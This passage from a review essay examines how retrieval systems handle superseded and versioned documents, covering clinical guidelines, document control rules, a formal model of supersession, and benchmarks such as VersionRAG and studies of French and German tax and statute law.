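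Several guidelines often cover the same decision. Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care*, compared 26 guidelines on preventing heart attacks and strokes in people who do not yet have cardiovascular disease. They extracted 581 recommendations and grouped those that answered the same clinical question into 124 clusters. They then rated each cluster for agreement on what to do and for the strength of the evidence:

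| Rating of the cluster | Number of clusters |
|---|---|
| Consistent advice, with a large body of strong evidence | 4 |
| Consistent advice, with less evidence or weaker evidence | 11 |
| Consistent advice, with conflicting evidence | 29 |
| Mildly inconsistent | 57 |
| Moderately inconsistent | 12 |
| Highly inconsistent | 11 |

*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) cites this review's most striking figures, that only 44 clusters were consistent and "merely" four highly so. Those numbers are accurate, but the advice agreed in all 44 clusters, and the four counted as highly consistent because they also had the most and strongest evidence. The guidelines disagreed often but usually mildly, with only 11 clusters highly inconsistent. The review covers one area of medicine, and 17 of its 26 guidelines came from North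 America, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Some disagreements matter a great deal to patients. One guideline suggested considering statins for people aged 75 and over who don't have diabetes and whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 7.5%. Another found too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms in this age group. An assistant can report both positions to a doctor who wants an overview. Bredehorst and colleagues compared guidelines for a similar purpose, to prepare an update of a German guideline.

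Blending guidelines into a single recommendation can go wrong even where they seem to agree, because the parts of a guideline depend on each other. Most guidelines in the review supported using a standard risk calculator, but they differed on which one. Some set thresholds for risk over ten years, while others described high-risk patients as those with a 15% to 20% risk, or more, over *five* years. If the yearly risk stays constant, a patient with a 20% risk over ten years has this risk over five:

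1 − √(1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.11

The patient's five-year risk is therefore about 11%, below the 15% threshold. An assistant that compared the ten-year score from one guideline with the five-year threshold from another would wrongly classify the patient as high-risk.

### Patients with several diseases

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have two or more. A patient with kidney disease and low blood pressure needs the guidelines for both, so a strict rule of one guideline per answer would leave out relevant advice.

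Xie and Du studied 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. They had language models translate each recommendation into a formal rule with a condition and an action, corrected the errors by hand, and used a logic program to find conflicting rules. They call a conflict *local* when the two rules apply to overlapping groups of patients and neither group contains the other. For instance, a kidney guideline may recommend the drug for long-term protection, while advice on low blood pressure warns against it. Each recommendation is sensible for a patient who has only the illness it addresses.

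They found 2,442 pairs of rules in local conflict, but only 115 pairs in which a rule for a subgroup contradicted a more general one, and 37 in which two rules gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients. These figures probably exaggerate the practical problem, because each warning is counted once for every recommendation it conflicts with. The figures also don't show how many real patients have both conditions.

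On a test set of 226 pairs, unaided language models caught only 8% to 18% of conflicts of all kinds. Xie and Du's own system did far better, but it had an advantage because they built the test set from its output, which experts had corrected. The models compared included GPT-5, and newer ones may do better. The most common translation error was the loss of context, as when a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) became a rule for everybody. Any system that cuts documents into chunks could make the same error.

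Xie and Du conclude that software needs a ranking of diseases to settle such conflicts. A fixed ranking seems too crude to me as a general rule for patient care, because mild kidney disease with dangerously low blood pressure calls for a different decision from severe kidney disease with slightly low blood pressure.

 Researchers have also compared giving a model nine guidelines with giving it one, and have tested whether models can tell successive editions apart.

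### How organisations control their procedures

Factories, airlines and power stations use *document control*, a set of rules about who may issue a procedure, how staff receive it and what happens to old copies. Clause 7.5.3 of the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, requires organisations to make documents available and suitable for use where and when people need them. Organisations must also control access, distribution and changes (for example, through version control), but they can choose how. The 2008 edition was more explicit about old copies, requiring organisations to prevent their unintended use and to mark any that they kept.

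Criterion VI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, a US nuclear regulation, requires authorised staff to review and approve procedures and drawings before release, and workers to have and use them where they do the job. Changes normally need approval from the same organisations that approved the original, so a mixture of two approved revisions counts as an unapproved change.

Aviation rules require maintenance staff to use current documents and to read several of them. Under 14 CFR 43.13, mechanics must follow the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or instructions, or use other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration. Under 14 CFR 145.109, repair stations must also keep current service bulletins and airworthiness directives at hand during the relevant work. An airworthiness directive is a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. If it conflicts with the manufacturer's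 service document it is based on, the directive takes priority under 14 CFR 39.27.

Even a current manual may contain instructions that do not apply to the aircraft a mechanic is working on. Manufacturers often limit a section to certain serial numbers or to aircraft with a particular modification, a limit mechanics call the section's *effectivity*. Two aircraft of the same model can therefore need different steps.

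### A worked example: opening a pressure cooker

In this invented example, a food factory heats glass jars of soup in a large pressure cooker. Under revision 7 of its procedure, operators release the pressure before they cool the jars. Too many jars crack, so engineers write revision 8, in which compressed air keeps the cooker under pressure during cooling. The cooker has no automatic lock to stop anyone opening it too early.

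| Step | Revision 7 | Revision 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shut the steam valve | Shut the steam valve |
| 2 | Open the vent and wait until the gauge reads zero | Turn on the compressed air and the cooling water |
| 3 | Turn on the cooling water | Wait until the jars are below 60°C |
| 4 | Wait until the jars are below 60°C | Turn off the air, open the vent and wait until the gauge reads zero |
| 5 | Turn off the cooling water | Turn off the cooling water |
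| 6 | Unlock the lid | Unlock the lid |

Both revisions are safe because the operator releases the pressure and cools the jars before unlocking the lid. But if an assistant retrieves steps 1 to 3 from revision 8 and steps 4 to 6 from revision 7, the operator turns on the compressed air, waits twice for the jars to cool to the same temperature, turns off the water and unlocks the lid without ever opening the vent. The lid may then fly off.

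The opposite mixture is dangerous too. An operator who follows steps 1 to 3 from revision 7 and steps 4 to 6 from revision 8 vents the cooker twice but never waits for the jars to cool, and could be scalded.

Either mixture would be hard to spot. Its six steps are in numerical order, and each step is copied word for word from an approved revision. The only visible clue is a repeated instruction, which looks like harmless caution. An assistant tidying the answer might delete the repetition.

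The same hazard arises if revision 8 takes effect while an operator is halfway through revision 7. Switching to the latest text at step 4 would produce the second mixture. The factory needs a rule for work in progress, such as finishing each batch under the revision it started under.

### Why the documents are exclusive

Statutes and contracts exclude other texts because of their legal force, which depends on whom the legislators or parties chose to bind.

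With drugs, the product matters as well as the label's authority, which comes from FDA approval. No approval could make the Abraxane dose safe for solvent-based paclitaxel. But knowledge about one product can be evidence about another if they are alike in the relevant way. Vascepa's label can help answer a question about how its generic works, unlike Birch's payment terms, which had no bearing on what Alder owed.

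Mixing interdependent steps from two revisions creates a problem even when both revisions are safe on their own and come from the same issuer for the same equipment. Mixing the pressure cooker's steps would be just as dangerous if the factory allowed operators to use either revision. Guidelines have a milder form of this problem when a threshold depends on a particular risk calculator.

These reasons call for different safeguards. A system can often handle legal force by checking the parties and dates, and product identity by checking the exact product. When steps depend on each other, it also needs the complete sequence. Even if a metadata filter admitted only revision 8, the operator would be in danger if the search left out step four.

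## Formal models of replacement and scope

In *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), Bacellar describes supersession mathematically and proves that some kinds of search must fail however good their embeddings are. But the proofs rest on assumptions about how documents replace each other, and these do not hold for all real documents.

### Closure, frontier and the two conditions

Bacellar writes Aₖ(q) for the set of k documents that an ordinary search ranks highest for a question q. These documents, called *anchors*, are usually on the right subject but may be out of date.

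The model adds a *supersession relation*, in which d ⇝ d′ means that d′ supersedes d. Two further definitions follow from it:

- The *authority closure* cl(A) contains the documents in A and everything that supersedes them, directly or through a chain of replacements.
- The *active frontier* front(D) contains the documents in D that nothing supersedes.

The search should find front(cl(Aₖ(q))), which is whatever now stands at the end of each chain that starts from an anchor. A retrieved set R is adequate if and only if it meets two conditions:

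1. front(cl(Aₖ(q))) ⊆ R, meaning that R includes the whole active frontier.
2. For each superseded document in R, R also includes at least one document that supersedes it.

For example, the concrete clause in Chakraborty and Guha's construction contract has versions from 2020 (d₁), 2022 (d₂) and 2024 (d₃), so d₁ ⇝ d₂ ⇝ d₃. If a search for the concrete grade returns only d₁, the closure is {d₁, d₂, d₃} and the frontier is {d₃}.

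| Retrieved set R | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {d₁} | Fails | Fails | No |
| {d₁, d₂} | Fails | Fails, because d₃ is missing | No |
| {d₃} | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| {d₁, d₃} | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| {d₁, d₂, d₃} | Holds | Holds | Yes |

The set {d₁, d₃} is adequate because d₃ supersedes d₁ indirectly, so the system does not have to fetch every document in the chain. The second condition is redundant within one chain because the newest clause supersedes all the others. It matters when R includes a document that was not an anchor, such as an old clause about steel whose replacement is missing.

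### Why similarity is not enough

Bacellar's first theorem distinguishes relevance from authority by showing that a search can find the documents that best match a question and still never find the one that supersedes them. The paper illustrates this with 12,250 synthetic records about share trading by employees of investment firms. An employee has permission to trade a share, and the firm later announces a blackout, a period when nobody may trade it. For queries about whether the permission was still valid, the search engines never placed the blackout notice in their first five results, and its average rank was about 450th.

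A second theorem is that a system can guarantee success only if it also searches for documents by scope or date, regardless of their similarity to the question. The paper's *two-stage* method does this by finding an anchor document through ordinary search, reading its scope (here the employee and the share), and looking up later documents with the same scope. It then removes whatever those later documents supersede.

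If the scope points to a single chain, this method succeeds exactly as often as the first search finds the anchor. Bacellar presents that rate as a ceiling for every system when the superseding document shares no vocabulary with the question. That claim seems too strong, because a system that can read the scope from the question itself doesn't need an anchor. In one of the paper's own tests, software did this by taking the product name and the identifier of a security flaw from each question, and it found the right release note in all 159 cases.

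### The scope ceiling

Sometimes the scope does not point to a single chain. Suppose a supplier files eight documents under one client's name, a contract and an amendment for each of four projects. A question about one project concerns a chain of two documents. Bacellar's measure of the ambiguity, κ, compares the number of documents that share the scope with the number in the relevant chain:

κ = 8 ÷ 2 = 4

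φ = min(1, 1/κ) = min(1, 1/4) = 0.25

Here φ is the scope ceiling. A method that uses only scope labels and dates may be unable to tell the four projects apart, so in the worst case it can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. The ceiling is lower still if the first search can miss the anchor. If that search finds an anchor 90% of the time, the limit is 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5%.

This is a worst-case bound. The proof sets up the rival chains so that labels and dates give no clue, swaps them around, and shows that no fixed method can be right in more than one arrangement out of four. Real records are often easier to resolve. When Bacellar mixed records with overlapping scopes into the share-trading test, a method that relied on dates still succeeded on 65.2% of the hardest questions. Adding rules about which kinds of event cancel which others raised this to 77.6%. The bound doesn't apply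 to a method with such rules, because it has access to the supersession relation. An easier solution for the supplier is to file documents by project as well as by client, which reduces κ to 1.

The proof also uses κ as the number of rival chains, which matches the ratio above only if the chains are equally long. With one rival chain of six documents, κ would still be 4, but a guess between the two chains would be right half the time.

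### Tests on three collections of records

Bacellar tested the two-stage method on real pairs of documents from three fields. The figures below give the share of questions for which the later document appeared in the first five results.

| Collection | Pairs | Keyword search | Embedding search | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisories and release notes for the fixes | 159 | 13.8% | 27.0% | 97.5% |
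| Overruled Supreme Court decisions and the decisions that overruled them | 122 | 89.3% | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| FDA drug labels and recall notices | 500 | 0.4% | 6.4% | 77.4% |

The gains over embedding search are very large, and bigger embedding models did not close the gap. On the security questions, seven embedding models with 22 million to 335 million parameters all scored between 21% and 29%.

However, the two-stage method had an important advantage in the security test. Each advisory's identifier served as a key to its release note, so the index already contained the link that the other methods had to discover. The result is good evidence that software should follow such links where they exist, but it provides little evidence about collections where nobody has recorded them.

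For the court decisions, the comparison with embedding search overstates the two-stage method's advantage. Plain keyword search scored only 3.3 points lower than the two-stage method, a difference within the range of chance. Keyword search does well here because a court that overrules a decision normally names it. When the two-stage method used keyword search to find its anchors, it scored 83.6%, below keyword search alone.

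The FDA questions had a different weakness. They took the form "Is the drug indicated for [a condition] still approved?" without naming the drug. Many drugs can treat the same condition, such as high blood pressure, so the two-stage method sometimes chose the wrong label and then found the wrong recall. A careful pharmacist would probably ask which drug the person meant.

Bacellar also tested whether better search led to better answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, received the search results for the 159 security flaws and had to state whether a fix existed. It wrongly answered "not patched" in 39.0% of cases with embedding search and 16.4% with the two-stage method.

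That is a real improvement, but every flaw in the test had a fix, so a model that always answered "patched" would have scored perfectly. The test therefore couldn't show whether a model would call an unpatched flaw patched, which is arguably the more dangerous error. The figures also imply that at least 22 of the 26 remaining errors occurred with the right release note in the prompt. None of the release notes contained the identifier of the flaw it fixed, which may explain why the model failed to match the notes to the flaws.

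### Old and new in the same prompt

Bacellar's conditions do not stop a model from merging documents. The set in the last row of the table on the concrete clauses is adequate under these conditions, yet it gives the model three different grades to choose from. Chakraborty and Guha use this result as their example of a failed search, because all three passages match a question about the station box.

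Bacellar partly accepts this point, noting that a system can get a perfect retrieval score without removing superseded documents but must remove them to produce good answers, because old evidence leads models into confident errors. The experiment Bacellar cites compared two retrieval methods, so it didn't isolate the effect of removing old documents. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) shows more directly that outdated passages can cause a model to give a wrong answer to a question it gets right without any passages.

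Removing old documents by default would cause other errors. For example, the original 30-day term still governs Alder's invoice of 15 June. Removal also would not always help with current questions. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model was asked for the legal basis of customs rules as of May 2024. The model named the superseded Act of 1969 instead of the correct Act of 2023, both from memory and when given the authoritative document. Conditions on the retrieved set cannot stop a model from relying on what it learned in training.

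### Does a recall cancel an approval?

American regulations do not support the FDA test's assumption that a recall notice supersedes the drug's approved label. eCFR's *General Provisions* define a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that FDA considers in violation of the law. Under eCFR's *Recall communications*, the firm's notice should identify the affected lot numbers. FDA's *Enforcement Report API Definitions* list fields for those numbers and for the date FDA terminated the recall. A recall can therefore apply to a few batches for a few months while the approval continues.

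Ending an approval is a separate procedure. The eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* normally requires the FDA to notify the company and offer it a hearing. Grounds for withdrawal include new evidence that a drug is unsafe or lacks proof that it works, but a recall is not itself a ground.

If FDA believes a problem is serious enough, it may ask the company to give up its right to a hearing and take the product off the market, and then withdraw the approval. FDA's *Withdrawn CDER Product-Specific Guidances* lists obeticholic acid tablets and olaparib capsules among the products whose approvals ended this way.

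After an ordinary recall, the answer to "Is this drug still approved?" is yes, with a warning about the affected lots, and an assistant needs both the label and the notice to give it. Treating the notice as a replacement would discard the dosing instructions for every unaffected packet and might frighten patients into stopping their treatment. In FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder*, Elder, who heads the agency's recalls branch, explains that doctors may keep prescribing a product after a recall that extends only to wholesalers, and warns that stopping a drug unnecessarily can be more harmful. Bacellar's 77.4% measures how often the system found the linked recall notice, not how often it had the document that settled whether the drug was approved.

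The security collection has a milder version of the same problem. GitHub Advisory Database's *Prototype Pollution in lodash* (2019), which covers a flaw in a widely used JavaScript library, lists versions before 4.17.12 as vulnerable and recommends updating. The advisory remained true after the fix, and anyone still running an older version needs it. Of the three collections, the overruled court decisions fit the model best, although a court can overrule one part of a decision and leave the rest.

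### Partial changes and several authorities

The supersession relation is all or nothing, so it handles partial amendments badly. Suppose each document in the construction contract is one unit. If the 2024 addendum supersedes the 2020 contract, the frontier contains only the addendum, and the 14-day curing time is lost. If the addendum does not supersede the contract, the old Grade 25 requirement still counts as active.

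Treating each clause as a separate document, as in the chain above, solves that example, but not all clauses make sense alone. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* cites an item in Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution that refers to religious entities and temples and their charitable organisations. Read alone, the item has no legal effect, because the opening words of the article state what the constitution provides for these bodies.

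Amendments must also be applied correctly before anyone can search the amended text, and language models do this unreliably. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Prior and colleagues in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

Legal documents are connected in other ways too. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests models on seven relations between legal acts. Some, such as repeal, are forms of supersession. But one act may also *complete* another, so a reader needs both, or *extend the validity* of an earlier act, which then still applies because of the newer one. An arrow that means only "supersedes" can't represent either relation.

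Bacellar's theorems also assume a single authority, and the paper leaves cases with several simultaneous authorities open. Such cases are common. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) examines whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. The paper's original list of what this decision requires had two provisions, each in the version for the right year. A retriever that followed both dates and cross-references found both provisions for all 12 years from 2015 to 2026. Selecting by date alone recovered 50% of what the list required, and following cross-references through current texts recovered 25%. But the perfect score depended on that short list, which left out many of the law's transitional rules.

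*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010) recounts earlier work in logic by Governatori and colleagues, who had already distinguished removing a norm together with all its effects from removing it while leaving some past effects in place. Alder would still owe a late fee from before an amendment under the second kind of removal, but not under the first. Bacellar's frontier does not record this difference.

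### A condition for combining claims

A search can return an adequate set without settling which of its statements belong in one answer. A simple condition helps with this. It is a definition for the purpose of explanation, not a theorem. Let S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ be the scopes of the claims that an answer uses, each understood as the set of cases to which the claim applies. The answer may combine them for a case x only if

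x ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

The case must fall within every scope. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) uses a similar test for single rules, in which a norm is active when the facts of a situation entail the norm's context.

The 24-month retail warranty does not cover the Program X customer's toaster, so an answer cannot join that term to the registration rule. Alder's invoice of 1 September falls within the scope of both the 45-day term and the 2% fee, so an answer can join those two. Birch's 60-day term is out of scope for that invoice.

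A single out-of-scope claim invalidates the answer. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), a paper on arguments that a system is safe, distinguishes *fusion*, in which several sources inform one claim, from *logical combination*, in which different claims together support a conclusion. An answer built from payment terms is a conclusion that requires all its premises, so one false premise defeats it.

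The joint-scope condition is necessary but not sufficient, partly because it works only if the scopes already reflect supersession. Alder's original contract gives no end date for its 30-day term, so based on its text alone, the September invoice would fall within the scope of both the 30-day and 45-day terms.

The condition can also hold for two conflicting rules, such as the kidney and blood-pressure advice on SGLT2 inhibitors for a patient with both illnesses. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) describes traditional legal principles for such conflicts, including that the later rule prevails over the earlier and the specific over the general. These two principles can favor different rules, as they did in *Mancari*, and a doctor cannot use either to determine which illness is the greater danger to this patient.

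Interdependent steps are another exception. If both revisions of the soup factory's procedure were in use, even the dangerous mixtures of their steps would satisfy the condition, unless scope were assigned to the whole sequence rather than to each step.

Finally, the condition covers only the claims that an answer uses, so it cannot detect a missing claim. The Salesforce agent that refused a return after 90 days relied on a policy that did apply to the customer. Bacellar's conditions would not necessarily have helped either, because an exception for certain members does not supersede the general policy. The system has to find the exception through some other link, or have some indication that it should look for one.

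## Experiments on retrieving the right version

Version 2.1 of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, added a setting called `bias` to one of its components, with a default value of True. Version 2.0 has no such setting. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked a standard RAG system for the default value of `bias` in PyTorch 2.0. The system ranked the 2.0 page last of the seven versions in the collection.

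The later pages ranked higher because they describe `bias`, the main subject of the question. The 2.0 page is the right source even though it never mentions the setting, because the omission shows that version 2.0 doesn't have it. Including the version number in the question made little difference, since one number barely changes the embedding of a whole passage. In other cases, different versions get the same score. For a question about Node.js, another programming tool, chunks from two versions contradicted each other but both scored 0.92.

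### How VersionRAG finds a version

VersionRAG is a search system built to avoid this. It prepares a collection in five steps:

1. It records the title, version and type of each file. Ordinary software reads the version from the filename or header, and a language model does so if neither includes one.
2. It groups the files that are versions of the same document.
3. It puts each group in order, using a numerical key so that version 2.10 comes after 2.4. Alphabetical sorting would reverse them.
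4. It cuts the files into chunks of at most 1,024 characters and tags every chunk with its document and version.
5. It compares each version with the next, and a language model describes the differences in words. The system stores each description as a *change record* linked to the two versions. If the file is a changelog, a published list of changes, the model reads the changes from it directly.

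The result is a graph, a set of linked records. Each document links to its versions, each version to its chunks, and neighbouring versions to the changes between them.

When a question arrives, a language model decides what type it is and extracts any document name and version number. The prompt lists the documents in the collection, and the model has to use a name from that list. The question then takes one of three routes:

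- **Content.** "What is the default value of `dim_feedforward` in PyTorch 2.5?" names a version, so the system searches by similarity but admits only chunks tagged 2.5. Six other versions of the page have the same list of settings, and the filter excludes them all.
- **Versions.** "What is the latest NumPy version you know of?" needs no text search. The system reads the ordered list of versions.
- **Changes.** "In which Go version was the Map.Clear method added?" goes to the change records. The system applies no version filter here, because the version is what the user wants to know.

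For the `bias` question, the filter would let through only the 2.0 page, and the model should then report that it found no such setting. The software test set has 31 questions about missing features like this one, with "No information available" as the correct answer. A system that failed to find the right page might give the same reply, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that the system recognised the feature was missing.

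### How much a simple filter achieves

Stuhlmann and colleagues built two sets of test questions. VersionQA-Software has 869 questions about 882 document versions, and VersionQA-Legal has 547 questions about 355 versions of parts of five UK Acts. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and answers. Two annotators checked a sample of 120 answers and found two wrong, both because the versions were in the wrong order. In one, a trial release was placed after the final release with the same number.

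The current version of the paper tests four fairly small models: GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3-32B. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among them.

| System | Software | UK legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 34–58% | 21–26% |
| GraphRAG, a general-purpose graph | 24–39% | Not tested |
| TG-RAG, a graph organised by date | 34–52% | 13–32% |
| VersionRAG without change records | 79–87% | 65–70% |
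| VersionRAG | 84–94% | 68–75% |

A language model graded the answers. The researchers re-marked 306 of its verdicts on software answers by hand and estimated that 2.5% of its acceptances and 5.5% of its rejections were wrong. Errors of that size could not explain a gap of 27 points or more between plain RAG and VersionRAG.

The mix of questions probably widens the gap. The test has roughly equal numbers of six question types, so about a third of the software questions concern changes and a sixth concern which versions exist. Chunk search is badly suited to both. An operator whose users mostly ask about the contents of a single version might see a smaller improvement.

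To test whether the graph was necessary, the researchers switched off the graph database and kept the tags. The same language model extracted the document and version from each question, and a metadata filter limited an ordinary similarity search to them. With GPT-5.4 mini, this design scored 85.5%, against 86.1% for the graph without change records. The p-value was 0.48, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about half the time even if the designs were equally accurate. Plain RAG scored 40.5% with the same model, so the tags and the filter produced most of the gain.

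That is good news for anyone running such a system, because many search databases already support these filters. However, the comparison used only one model, and the filter had the benefit of clean tags.

### When was this added?

The complete VersionRAG system reached 94.4% accuracy with GPT-5.4 mini, and the further gain came almost entirely from questions about changes. Removing the change records altered accuracy on the other questions by at most one percentage point with any model. On questions about when something changed, removing them lowered GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 86% to 59%, and the four models lost an average of 28 points.

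These questions are hard because the answer may not be in any document. The manual for Python 3.13 describes an option called PYTHON_PRESITE, and the manual for 3.12 does not mention it. A chunk from the 3.13 manual proves that the option exists in 3.13, but it can't show that the option was missing from 3.12. "Added in 3.13" is true only if both of these hold:

present in version 3.13, and absent from version 3.12

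To answer a question about what changed between versions, a system has to compare the two, but ordinary search rarely retrieves the matching parts of both. Without change records, the models usually guessed, and about 88% of their wrong answers to these questions were stated confidently. In one case, the model answered 3.7 when the correct version was 3.13.

The comparison also requires putting the versions in the right order, which may differ from the order of their dates. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day. The documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10, so if a system sorted by date, features introduced in 3.8 would appear to have been removed in 3.6.15.

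Stuhlmann and colleagues blame this mismatch for the poor results of TG-RAG, which organizes facts by date. From the software collection, it built 732 records for dates and only 5 for versions, because it rejected most version numbers as invalid dates. But the mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because TG-RAG still scored no more than 32% on the legal collection, where the versions are dates. The researchers used its standard settings on both collections, so tuning might improve its results.

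Legal changes can be tiny compared with the documents that contain them. One part of the Localism Act 2011 runs to more than 100,000 characters, and its versions of November 2012 and May 2022 differ in a single subparagraph. But the UK's official legislation website adds notes that give the date a provision was inserted or removed. The annotators found the date of the change stated in the text for nine of the ten legal "when did this change" questions they sampled, compared with one of ten for software. For British statutes, good search of the existing text may often be enough to answer such questions.

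When about three quarters of the versions were removed from the archive, the share of answers naming the correct version fell from 82% to 20%, but the system still found the right gap between surviving versions 85% of the time. A system that knows its archive has gaps should therefore answer with a range. For example, if the archive holds only versions 3.9 and 3.12 and a feature arrived in 3.10, the system should say "added after 3.9 and no later than 3.12", because "added in 3.12" would be false.

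### French tax law

Software users often state a version number, but people with legal questions are more likely to give a date, so the system has to work out which version of the law applied then. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested this on the French tax code, where Parliament changes rates and thresholds almost every year.

Article 219 sets the standard rate of corporate income tax. The rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and it has been 25% since 2022. The article number never changed and the wording changed little. A system that holds only today's code will therefore cite the right article for a question about 2018 but give the wrong rate, 25% instead of 33⅓%.

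The researchers collected 32,436 versions of tax provisions, each with the dates it started and stopped applying. Their test, FiscalQA Pro, has 209 scored questions that ask for a figure as of a stated date. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, answered them. An answer counted as correct if it had both the right article number and the right figure. Software checked both, without using a model as judge.

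| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.0% |
| The right article, in its current version | 2.7% |
| The right article, in the version for the stated date | 99.1% |
| Five articles found by search, each in the version for the stated date | 98.3% |

Before the test, the researchers discarded every question that any of the models answered correctly from memory in any of four attempts. They also discarded questions whose answer still appeared in the current law, with one exception among the final 209. This selection almost guaranteed low scores when the models had no documents or only the current text, so the first two figures do not mean that AI systems get 97% of French tax questions wrong. Article 219 isn't among the scored questions because leading models have memorised its rates.

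The last two rows are more informative. Models given the right version almost always found the figure, and the search supplied that version for 99% of questions. The search first identified the article by similarity. An index with up to three versions of each article (the first, a middle one and the last) was enough for this step. The system then used the stored dates to select the version, so similarity search never had to separate near-identical texts. Bacellar's two-stage method, from the formal work on supersession, divides the task in much the same way.

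The test was easier because the question named the article in 175 of the 209 cases and every question had one clear date. It did not include questions about future law, about an article "as it stood before" a certain reform, or about the difference between two versions. Outsiders can't rerun the search system because its trained model, index and code are proprietary, but they can check the scoring because the researchers published the models' answers.

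### German law, with fewer questions removed

A German study gives a better idea of how models do on questions that weren't selected because models failed them. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 697 questions with a language model and had legal experts review them. The experts kept 312. An amendment had to affect the answer to each question, whether or not models already knew the law.

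In one question, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful at the time, but police have been able to order such tests themselves since 24 August 2017, so current law gives the opposite result.

The system in this study used a fixed text pattern to find the date in a question, then searched only provisions valid on that date. One variant searched by embedding, and the other had the model choose from the statute's table of contents. The table shows how often each model reached the correct outcome on 113 questions that depended on an older version of one provision.

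| Model | No documents | Web search | Date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

The filter helped every model, but much less than in the French test. The scores without documents look higher partly because many questions have a yes-or-no answer, which a model can guess. They would probably be higher still with a different prompt. The models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided, though in this condition there were none, and to decline if the information was insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions.

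With the filter, the models' handling of versions earned full marks on 47% to 73% of the German questions, well below the 98% in the French study. The French questions asked for a single figure, whereas the German ones required the model to find the relevant rules and apply them to a story. Prior and colleagues report that removing the filter for a subset of questions caused a "substantial drop in accuracy", but give no figures.

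Web search was least reliable for older events. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores were 0.20 to 0.24 points lower for events before late October 2014 than for later ones. Search engines tend to favour recent pages, which usually describe current law.

A date filter also lets a system combine provisions that belong together. In another question, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. A correct answer needs several sections of the commercial code, including one that limited the auditor's liability to €1 million at the time. The limit is now €1.5 million for companies of this kind. Filtering each section by the date of the audit correctly supplies the old limit along with any sections that have not changed.

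### Graphs compared with filters

Researchers use "graph" for very different designs, and a poor result for one is weak evidence about another. GraphRAG has a language model extract entities and relationships from every chunk. It did worse than plain RAG with all four models in the software test, because the statements it links to a given feature can come from any version. It also used 135,000 to 175,000 model tokens for each new document version, compared with fewer than 6,000 for VersionRAG.

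Legal graphs usually start from a law's official structure. In *An Ontology-Driven Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025), a law has components such as articles, each component has date-stamped versions, and each version has its text in one or more languages. de Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, adds a fixed set of operations through which an AI agent can query such a graph. To answer a question about a past date, the agent might:

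1. identify the provision that the user means;
2. request the version valid on that date;
3. retrieve the headings and opening words that govern it;
4. trace the act that produced that wording.

A language model interprets the question and writes the final answer. Between those steps, once the agent has an exact identifier and a date, the operations always return the same result from the same graph. This prevents some easily missed errors, such as a model writing its own database query and forgetting the date condition. It would not help if the agent requested the wrong date, since a wrong date can still be valid. The paper is a specification and reports no accuracy figures, so it is not yet known whether the extra structure produces better answers than a filter.

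The French and German systems did not use a graph, and their results suggest that a filter is enough when a question identifies its document and date. A graph is more useful when the answer depends on links between texts, such as the link between an article and the amendment that changed it, or between an item and the opening words that apply to it, as in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution.

Even then, a system may not need a graph database. VersionRAG's change records are short descriptions with two version numbers attached, which an ordinary database could also store. The filter that nearly matched the graph had no change records, so the experiment did not test whether adding them would have let it match the full system.

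### Missing tags, branches and unstated dates

Filters and graphs both depend on correctly recorded information. In the French data, 20 entries had placeholder dates in the years 2222 and 2999. The researchers noticed and excluded these entries, but a filter that took the dates literally could have treated them as law for the distant future.

In *TimelyRAG*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 12,000 questions in Korean about rules that change through amendments, then compared ways of using dates with the same keyword search. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right documents appear nearer the top of the first five results.

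| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.209 |
| Filter using dates extracted by fixed rules | 0.168 |
| TimelyRAG, which adjusts the ranking | 0.282 |
| Filter using the correct dates | 0.332 |

The filter was the best method with perfect dates and worse than no filter with imperfect ones. The likely reason is that a filter removes a document completely when its date is wrong or missing. TimelyRAG only moves it down the list:

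score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × fit with the date

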